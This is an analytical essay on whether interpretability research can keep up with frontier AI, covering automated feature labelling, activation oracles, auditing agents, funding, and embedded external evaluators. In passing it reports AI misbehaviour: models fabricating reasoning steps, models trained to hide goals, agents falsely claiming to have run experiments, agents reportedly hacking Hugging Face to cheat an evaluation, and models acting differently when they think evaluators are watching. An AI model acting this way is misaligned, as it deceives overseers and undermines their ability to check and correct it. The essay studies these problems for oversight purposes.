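Even when models are released quickly, researchers have enough time to explain a handful of chosen behaviours, though knowing which prompts to choose is the harder problem. Google has recently averaged twelve days between models, or about 70 working hours. If a satisfying explanation takes four to eight hours, one researcher could explain between 9 and 17 short prompts in that time, not counting the time needed to test the explanations.

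### Whether the hours grow with size and length

None of these studies timed people explaining the same behaviour in models of different sizes, so they give only indirect evidence of how size affects the hours needed. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, about 36 times as many as GPT-2 small, but its explanation has only 45 components, compared with 26 for GPT-2 small. The two counts aren't equivalent, because the 45 cover only the end of Chinchilla's circuit. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found signs of more complex behaviour on the same task.

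Attribution graphs suggest that explaining a behaviour in a larger model takes moderately more reading. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 88 active features per token, compared with 235 for Haiku. Haiku's transcoder also left about twice as much error, so the extra reading would still give a less complete account. But larger models can be clearer in some respects. Ameisen and colleagues used Haiku to illustrate addition because its patterns were easier to see than the 18-layer model's. Hours per behaviour probably grow far more slowly than the number of weights, though nobody has measured this directly.

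Prompt length looks like a bigger problem. Before pruning, the number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length, and the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of prompt length. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a 1,000-token prompt would have 235,000 active features. Pruning these tenfold would still leave about 390 hours of reading.

That estimate may be much too high. In the pruned graphs that Lindsey and colleagues studied, the last token often had features in every layer, while earlier tokens kept only features from the early layers. If long prompts follow the same pattern, most of their tokens will take little time to analyse. Nanda and Lindsey list as an open question whether the graphs for prompts of thousands of tokens would depend on few positions or many.

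Long chains of reasoning are harder still to explain, because each graph covers only one output token. At one to two hours per token, one person would need six months to a year to explain every token in a 1,000-token chain. A researcher would instead pick out the few tokens where the model makes an important decision, and the written reasoning can help to find them.

A model's written reasoning can mislead researchers about how it reached an answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one in its activations. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that analysing reasoning thousands of words long would require improving its interpretability method and how people make sense of the results.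 It did not estimate how many hours such an analysis would take.

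## Handing the analysis to AI systems

Researchers doing manual interpretability spend most of their time reading examples, guessing what a component does and testing the guess. AI models can now do part of each task. They can label features for about a cent or less each and answer questions about activations, but they are much less reliable at investigating a whole model without help.

### Labels for less than a cent

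OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced the method that later work on automated labelling followed. GPT-4 described each neuron based on texts that activated it, and a second copy of GPT-4 used only the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a text. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the description scored.

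OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Most descriptions scored poorly, and only about one in 300 scored 0.8 or more. GPT-4 also did worse than people. Scores improved when a stronger model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its first attempt.

Predicting activations token by token takes long prompts. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, measured about 24,000 prompt tokens per scoring test in July 2024 and proposed two tests that need fewer than 800. In the detection test, a model reads a description of a feature and picks out the texts that should activate it. In the fuzzing test, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether they are the right ones.

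Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, spent more per description to get better descriptions. Their explainer generated 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and a small model they had trained to predict activations selected the best. The table compares the costs at 2024 prices. The first three rows are EleutherAI's estimates for the same set of features, and the last total is the published cost per neuron multiplied by the number of neurons.

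| Method | Parts to label | Total cost | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | 1.5 million GPT-2 features | About $200,000 | 13 cents |
| EleutherAI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.5 million GPT-2 features | $8,500 | 0.6 cents |
| EleutherAI, with Llama 3.1 | 1.5 million GPT-2 features | $1,300 | 0.09 cents |
| Choi and colleagues | 458,752 neurons | About $21,000 | 4.6 cents |

At the second row's price, labelling the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $190,000. Labelling a billion features would cost less than $6 million, which a frontier company could afford. The time people take to read features is therefore no longer a good reason to think a dictionary must stay unlabelled.

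It is less clear whether the labels are good enough. Choi and colleagues' labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for labels written by people. But the researchers had picked each of their labels for its high score on other texts, while people usually write labels to be understood.

Some features also can't be labelled from the texts that activate them. EleutherAI found one that was active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation, with no visible pattern, but that made "her" and "she" more likely in the output. The explainer produced the right label only after EleutherAI gave it the words the feature promotes. A later paper on the same labelling software, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, added a score for such cases that measures how well a description matches what happens when researchers change the feature.

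### Random networks that pass the test

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether these scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of them with random weights. The copies can't predict text. Llama 3.1 70B then described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder and took the fuzzing test.

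In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, but the gap between them was wider in the smaller models. The test still provides some information, since scores fell almost to chance in a control that gave every token a new random starting activation each time it appeared. Bricken and colleagues had also found earlier that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

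A random network can pass because it still processes the same word in a similar way each time. A dictionary can therefore find a feature for one particular word, and an explainer can describe that feature perfectly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature for a single word scores zero. In trained models the average rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers hold more abstract concepts. In the random networks it stayed low.

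Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using a random network as a comparison and measuring how abstract the features are. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, because it was also high in the control experiment, where the features meant nothing.

Dictionaries can also pass tests without much training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept important parts of each dictionary at random values. These dictionaries did about as well as fully trained ones on four kinds of test, including reconstruction and interpretability.

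Lamsiyah and colleagues propose grading the evidence for each label. Support is weak if the label fits a few chosen examples and moderate if it predicts activity on new texts. Strong support requires testing the label on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, and showing that it distinguishes the feature from similar ones. The cheap pipelines mostly compare activating texts with random ones, so their labels have moderate support at best. When EleutherAI had a model write new sentences from the labels, a significant fraction of the labels produced sentences that did not activate the corresponding feature.

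Stricter tests would still be affordable. If they made labels ten times as expensive, labelling the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $2 million, and a team could save most of that by testing only the labels it relies on.

### Circuits without testing every connection

Labels don't explain how features work together. Patching can test connections one at a time, but two layers with 115,000 features each have 13 billion possible connections between them, which is too many to test this way.

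Researchers already had a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates many effects at once from gradients. It still has to run every text forwards and backwards through the model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do without the backward runs. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the features' activations once and then looks for a small set of earlier features that predicts each later one:

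$$\min_A \; \lVert Z_j - A^{\top} Z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

$Z_i$ and $Z_j$ hold the activations at an earlier and a later layer, and each entry of $A$ is the strength of one connection. The second term pushes weak connections to zero.

On 17 small networks with known circuits, CircuitLasso took 16 seconds on average, compared with 49 seconds for the most accurate version of attribution patching. It got about as many connections wrong (3.2 per circuit versus 3.0). The researchers also used it to find features at one layer that tied predictions of people's professions to their gender. On Gemma 2 9B this took 107 seconds instead of 908, a slightly larger advantage than on smaller models.

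Saving 13 minutes matters little to a researcher who then spends hours working out what the features mean, manual work that the timings don't include. It matters more to an automated system searching for thousands of circuits. But $A$ has 13 billion entries for two layers of 115,000 features each, so the computation required still grows with the square of the dictionary size.

CircuitLasso also finds correlations, not causes. In GPT-2 small it connected a feature for words ending in "-self" with one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often appear in the same sentences. Its circuits are therefore best treated as candidates until a team has tested the important connections by intervention.

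Even a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which patching changed a model's answer through a route the model did not normally use. An automated researcher that gets credit for every intervention that works would collect many misleading results like this.

### Asking about activations in words

A more direct approach is to train a model to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to accept that model's activations as part of its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens before a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the network, they added a recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder:

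$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling makes the added part as large as the oracle's own activation. The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. These were questions about instructions given to the model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-weight model and 90 for a 70-billion-weight one, or about $30 and $270 at $3 per GPU-hour.

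In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Across four auditing tasks, the best oracles did at least as well as every earlier method that reads a model's internals. On three of the tasks, they also did at least as well as the best methods that use only the model's outputs.

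The oracles also worked on fine-tuned versions of a model without being retrained. This would help a team that has to study a new version every few weeks. However, the test versions differed from the originals in only one or two narrow ways, and ordinary fine-tuning changes much more.

The weakness of oracles is that they answer even when they lack the information to answer correctly. Karvonen and colleagues report frequent wrong guesses. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) found that an oracle's activations can contain a signal of uncertainty that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to detect particular concepts. A team that asks such an oracle about deception may get a "no" even when the activation contains information about deception.

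Oracles are also hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case a researcher could have learned as much by reading the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this on models that had learned facts about invented people, using a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracles recovered about 14% of the facts from open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5, so they can read some information that isn't in the text but miss most of it.

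*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that removes the need for questions with known answers. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

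These explanations can suggest ideas nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations showed that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

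The explanations also contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated over neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* warns against judging explanations by plausibility, because an implausible explanation could still describe the computation accurately.

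The main stage of training took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs for a 27-billion-weight model, or about $1,700 at the same price. But the method is expensive to run, because it generates about 500 tokens to explain each activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens, roughly 250 hours of reading, so another model has to read most of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of anything longer.

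### Agents that audit a model

An auditing agent decides for itself what to ask, which tools to use and what to conclude. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested one on a challenge that human teams had also faced, finding the hidden goal of a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often stuck to its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These rates may be too high because Anthropic had developed the agent on the same challenge.

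Two other agents had narrower tasks. One built tests for a behaviour a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it collected.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

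Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58% and used no access to the model's internals. Another AI model wrote many text openings, which the target model continued outside its usual chat format. Tools that read or change activations helped on the easier models, where the average success rate rose from 40% to 47%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering the model towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22%.

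Some of these tools had produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the agent often used them too little, couldn't tell signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. An agent that handles evidence better might therefore get more from the same tools.

Natural language autoencoders give some support for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model with the hidden goal. Agents that could read the autoencoders' explanations found the root cause even without the model's training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible. Sparse autoencoders again did not help. But agents with no interpretability tool also did well when they could search only the pretraining text, where the researchers had planted documents about the biases.

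In all these tests, someone had planted the behaviour and could check the answer. Problems that arise by accident may be subtler, so a developer can't infer from a 58% success rate on planted behaviours what share of a real model's problems an agent would find.

### Weaker explainers and untrusted ones

In several of these results, a stronger model analysed a weaker one. GPT-4 described GPT-2's neurons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited Claude Haiku 3.5. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use and must rely on a weaker model or a copy of the same model.

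Weaker models can probably do much of the analysis. Recognising what a set of texts has in common is far easier than doing everything the larger model does. Choi and colleagues trained an explainer with 8 billion weights, and its descriptions scored higher than those of a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's small commercial model. EleutherAI found that less capable models can score descriptions reliably on the cheaper tests.

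But Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* points out that in OpenAI's experiments, scores fell steeply as the model being explained grew. GPT-4 wrote all the explanations and was much stronger than every model it described, so the drop suggests that larger models are harder to describe even for a strong explainer. The experiments didn't test whether a weaker model can explain a stronger one. OpenAI also raised the possibility that some neurons represent concepts people have no words for. A weaker model might lack those concepts.

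Copies avoid that problem. Karvonen and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that models explain their own computations better than a different model can. But if a model has learned to hide something, its copy may have learned to hide it too. Karvonen and colleagues train their oracles on the original model and then apply them to fine-tuned versions, so an oracle can't have learned concealment from the fine-tuning. This precaution doesn't help if the original model had already learned to hide something.

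Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their explainer may be honest even when the model isn't, because training rewards it for putting everything important about the activation into the text. This argument is incomplete because the reward alone does not keep explanations readable. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while reconstruction of the activation kept improving. They prevented this by first training the explainer on ordinary summaries. They also confirmed their main findings with other methods, such as steering and inspecting the training data, and most teams would need to do the same before acting on an explanation.

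### Whether interpretability speeds up more than capabilities

The AI systems that speed up interpretability research also speed up the research that makes models more capable. If both kinds of research become five times as fast, each analysis takes a fifth of the time, but new models arrive five times as often, so interpretability is no closer to keeping up.

The comparison depends on what automation can't speed up. If it makes a share $p$ of the work $k$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

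$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

With $k = 20$, a field that can automate 75% of its work becomes 3.5 times as fast, and one that can automate 90% becomes 6.9 times as fast. The work that can't be automated soon limits the field's speed more than the quality of the AI models does.

One advantage interpretability has over capabilities research is that its experiments are small and limited mainly by people's time. Software can suppress a feature and rerun a short prompt in seconds. Capabilities research depends more on large training runs, and extra AI researchers do not shorten the wait for chips. If AI labour became nearly free, interpretability should therefore gain more.

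Interpretability gets the full benefit of AI agents only if they can choose good experiments as well as run them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis from useful evidence, so agents' judgement may limit the gain more than their speed does. Models with better judgement would help, but they would be at least as useful for capabilities research.

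The main disadvantage of interpretability is that its results are harder to check than those of training research. A team that changes a training method can see whether the new model scores higher. That test is imperfect, but it is quick and doesn't require anyone to understand why the change worked. A description of a circuit can be fluent and score well but still be wrong, as the random networks showed.

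*Prospects for Alignment Automation* is more optimistic. It argues that automated progress on interpretability is likely because it is possible to check that progress automatically, but that work on problems such as power-seeking lacks this basis for automation. This argument seems right for claims that make a definite prediction. Software can test what a feature stands for by swapping it for another, as in the Texas example, and can check whether an agent has found a planted goal.

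Other claims have no such test, including claims that an explanation is complete or that a model has no hidden goal. Even if an agent runs a thousand experiments without finding a problem, someone still has to judge whether it ran the right ones.

Agents also misreport their own work. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have switched off parts of a model when their code hadn't. The speaker's system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. The speaker concludes that automation won't advance the field unless evaluation becomes at least partly automatic, and that researchers don't yet have the tools to evaluate the evaluators.

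Until they do, people have to check the important findings. If checking takes a quarter of the original time, even infinitely fast agents can make the whole analysis only four times as fast. For labels and for claims that software can test, people need to check only a sample, so interpretability could plausibly speed up at least as much as capabilities research does. It will probably fall behind on showing that a model has no serious hidden problem, because automation speeds up the search for problems much more than it speeds up judging whether the search was good enough.

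## The people, money and model access available for the work

People still have to check the important findings of an automated analysis, so the pace of interpretability depends partly on how many people can do that. In Goodfire's essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from the second half of 2025, chief executive Eric Ho guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. This is the best public figure, but it may be low because Ho was arguing for more investment in the field and runs a company that would benefit from it.

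Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not appear to publish headcounts for their interpretability teams. The closest thing to a headcount is an Anthropic job advertisement from around April 2024, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, which describes a fast-growing team with three subteams. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) lists 18 authors, which gives a rough minimum for that company's research staff.

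Many of the field's researchers work outside the big companies. The January 2025 survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues had 29 authors at about 19 organisations. Nine were at universities, five were at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and most of the rest worked for nonprofits and small companies. An author list is only a rough guide to the field, but this one suggests that much of the field's expertise is at organisations without a frontier model to study.

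Publication counts are firmer than headcounts, but they measure output rather than staffing. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a database search for "mechanistic interpretability" found 3 publications in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth, and suggests there could be 300 to 500 a year by 2027. Such counts can miss work that companies publish only on their own websites, as Anthropic often does. They also suggest that more than 150 people do some interpretability work, since 100 papers with four authors each would list 400 names, though many could be repeats. Ho's figure covers only people who do it full-time.

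### Interpretability funding beside development budgets

In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The table compares this with what three AI companies spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, from their Hong Kong stock exchange listing documents. The second row is a rough estimate of the whole field's annual cost, based on Ho's figure of 150 researchers and assuming that each costs $1 million a year in pay, overheads and computing.

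| Item | Amount | Period | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's funding round | $150 million | February 2026 | Company announcement |
| 150 interpretability researchers | $150 million a year | 2025 | A guess multiplied by an assumption |
| OpenAI's research computing | About $5 billion | 2024 | Outside estimate |
| Z.ai's research computing | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | Company filing, excluding hardware it owns |
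| MiniMax's research computing | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | Company filing |

On these numbers, the whole field cost about as much in 2025 as MiniMax's research computing, and OpenAI spent that much every 11 days in 2024. Even if the second row is wrong by a factor of three, the field still cost less than a tenth of OpenAI's figure. The development budgets also leave out salaries, so the real gap is larger. No comparable public figure seems to exist for 2026, but the companies have probably increased their spending since.

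Google DeepMind is one of the few teams that disclose how much compute they use for interpretability. The computing for its Gemma Scope project would cost about $140,000, not counting storage, on H100s running at 40% of peak at $3 per GPU-hour. A university group could plausibly raise that much.

### Who can read the activations

Outside researchers cannot get the weights of a closed model, however large their grant. Users of Claude or GPT-6 send text over the internet and get text back, while the activations stay on the company's servers. Without activations, nobody can fit a probe, train a dictionary or draw an attribution graph. Companies guard the weights because anyone who copies them has the whole model.

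Outsiders therefore study open models, using free dictionary suites such as Gemma Scope. The best open model in the earlier comparison, Kimi K3, was four to nine months behind the frontier when Cammarata audited its neurons. This delay does little harm to the development of methods, since most carry over to newer models, but it is a much bigger problem for checking a particular model, because nobody can find out by studying Kimi K3 whether Claude Fable 5.2 has a hidden goal.

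Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, so a researcher with the weights may find the mechanism behind a behaviour but not what caused the model to learn it. Ai2, an American nonprofit, releases its models' weights along with the data and code it uses to train them after pretraining. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire had used this data and code to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and then test fixes.

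Company staff can also study a model before it is finished. Outsiders have usually received only the final version, shortly before release. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally long before it releases them.

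### Outside researchers at OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Goodfire's pilot is the most directly about interpretability. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and use the company's own software to analyse the insides of models. They will mainly monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

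Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. It still helps interpretability keep pace, because it gives experienced people access to models that outsiders normally can't study. It does less to give the public an independent check.

The other three pilots focus more on behaviour and company records:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
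- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can sample versions of the model from different points in that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for Transluce's access. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. The terms do not mention activations or weights. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board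 will get the full findings.

Apollo is also dissatisfied. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo can describe these limits publicly, so readers will at least know what it couldn't examine. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo had warned that such schemes might achieve little if evaluators lacked sufficient access, resources or influence over decisions.

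### Whether independent auditors can keep up

Audits require enough qualified people as well as model access. In a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko found that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. There is still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. This is hard in a field as small as interpretability. If five frontier developers each needed ten outside researchers, that would take a third of Ho's 150. Chiodo also argues that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents are no more useful to them than none. A company's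 experts would have to take time from their own research to talk to auditors, so outside audits would occupy interpretability researchers on both sides.

Timing is also a problem because, at Google's recent pace, a company would release about ten models during an audit that took four months, as Apollo's did.

Krywko also describes a Transluce study that illustrates why auditors may increasingly need to see inside models. The researchers gave models the same tasks but changed who the model thought it was talking to. When a model thought it was talking to an employee of an AI company, its answers tended to be more cautious and its reasoning longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this recognition is no longer visible in newer ones.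 An auditor who reads only outputs and written reasoning could therefore miss it, while a probe of the model's internals might still detect it.

Chiodo worries that auditors placed inside companies will make friends with the staff and become reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

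### Whether more money would close the gap

If money were the main limit, any failure of interpretability to keep pace would result from how companies choose to spend their budgets, and they could choose differently. This is largely true of compute, since even a generous set of dictionaries for every model would take only a percent or two of a budget like OpenAI's. Hiring also looks affordable. On the assumptions above, doubling the number of full-time researchers would cost another $150 million a year, or 3% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

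OpenAI has considered spending far more than that to buy Goodfire, an interpretability startup. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in summer 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. The price would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation and about as much as OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more useful as a separate company.

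But buying Goodfire would not have created any new interpretability researchers. In the short run, a company that offers higher pay mostly hires experts away from other employers. Goodfire hired founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as professors on leave. Atticus Geiger was at a small research group when the open-problems survey came out in January 2025, and in September 2026 he was an author on Goodfire's paper.

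Over a few years, money should attract new people to the field, and the growth in papers shows that they are already coming. Some of the work also needs more common skills. Goodfire's project on Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, depended heavily on engineers who could make a large model run quickly. Experience takes longer to build, and a researcher who entered the field in 2025 has had at most two years to learn which plausible explanations turn out to be wrong.

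AI agents can stand in for some of the missing staff, but they also need supervision. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The study covers the whole company, so it can't show how much time Anthropic's interpretability researchers spend supervising agents. It also found that Anthropic was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. If interpretability teams do the same, fewer people will get the practice they need to become experienced researchers.

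Model access depends less on money than hiring does. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, and OpenAI is providing only compute, equipment and desks. Giving outsiders access creates security risks and takes staff time, but a company could approve more of their requests without waiting for new experts to be trained.

The best argument against treating pace as a budget problem is that researchers still disagree about basic questions, including whether to study neurons or dictionary features. Ho, who is optimistic, concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can ever explain. A much larger budget in 2024 would probably have paid for many more sparse autoencoders, which later did little to help the auditing agents that Sheshadri and colleagues tested. By contrast, the field could easily have afforded the Jacobian lens before 2026, but nobody had developed it.

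More researchers would probably produce more ideas, but not in proportion to their number, because some discoveries have to come before others. If half the work has to happen in sequence, a field with ten times as many people would move only about 1.8 times as fast. This constraint matters most for explaining a whole model. Teams can use existing methods to train probes for known problems or investigate a particular incident, and the main limits on that work are how many people a company assigns and which models it lets them see.

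## Forecasts that the methods will mature too late

If some discoveries have to come before others, more money can speed the field up only so much, and the number of years left matters a great deal. Several prominent researchers have published forecasts of that number since 2025, and their earliest deadline is 2027.

### What "too late" means

Interpretability comes too late for a particular use if the methods reach the level that the use requires only after models have started to need it. Write $T_{\text{ready}}(r)$ for the date when the methods reach level $r$, and $T_{\text{need}}(r)$ for the date when some model first needs them at that level. The timing claim is then

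$$T_{\text{ready}}(r) > T_{\text{need}}(r)$$

A model needs interpretability at level $r$ once easier safeguards, such as behavioural tests, no longer control the risk by themselves. The forecast that interpretability will be late compares that date with the date when the methods reach level $r$, so it needs evidence about both. Even if capabilities grew very quickly, interpretability wouldn't be late as long as behavioural tests still controlled the risk.

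The dates in this table are invented, to show how the verdict changes with the level required.

| Level required | Methods ready | Models need it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a problem that someone has already described | 2025 | 2027 | Two years early |
| Find most serious problems without a description | 2029 | 2028 | One year late |
| Show that a model has no hidden goal | 2040 | 2030 | Ten years late |

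People who accept all six dates could still disagree about whether interpretability will be late if they have different uses in mind. Whether a slowdown would help also depends on the use. If developers slowed capabilities enough to delay every date in the third column by 18 months, the methods for finding most serious problems would arrive six months early, but a proof that a model has no hidden goal would still come more than eight years late.

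Nobody knows when interpretability methods will mature or when the AI models that need them will arrive, so a careful forecaster would give a probability that the methods will be late. Most published positions instead give only one of the two dates, or neither.

### A race with dates on both sides

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would also "bet strongly" that, on its current trajectory, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He compared this use of interpretability to an MRI scan. Anthropic's own, more modest goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

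His main reason for optimism was the field's rapid progress. A year earlier, nobody could trace a model's reasoning or identify millions of concepts inside it, but by April 2025 researchers could do both, at least in part.

Taken at face value, these dates put the full MRI roughly three to nine years after the first systems that need it. Amodei proposed to narrow the gap with export controls on chips, which he thought could give the United States a one- or two-year lead over China. American companies could then spend part of that lead on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. But even a two-year lead would be shorter than the smallest gap. For the MRI to arrive in time, research would have to move faster than its 2025 trajectory, or powerful AI would have to arrive later than the earliest date Amodei gave. To speed up the research, he called on companies and academics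 to put more people on the problem.

Amodei's 2027 goal of detecting most problems matters more for the timing claim than the full MRI does, because he expects the first very powerful systems at about the same time. If detecting most problems is enough for those systems, his dates leave it unclear which will come first, but if they need the full MRI, his dates imply that it will come too late unless something changes.

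### Doubts about returns and reliability

A month later, Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and a co-author advised the field to assume that mechanistic interpretability will not work out. Their essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), bases this advice on the field's record and the complexity of the models.

Over about a decade, several interpretability methods raised hopes and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of a model's layers to random values. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset. Work on the language model Chinchilla took months, according to the essay, and produced only a partial explanation. Sparse autoencoders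 did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

How long the field waits for a lasting method depends on how often major new methods appear and how often one holds up. If a new method appeared every two years and one in five lasted, the field would wait about ten years for each success. New methods have come faster since the essay appeared. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens all arrived within about a year. Nobody can yet estimate how many of them will last, because critics have had little time to find their flaws. The case against sparse autoencoders has grown stronger, because they later gave auditing agents little help.

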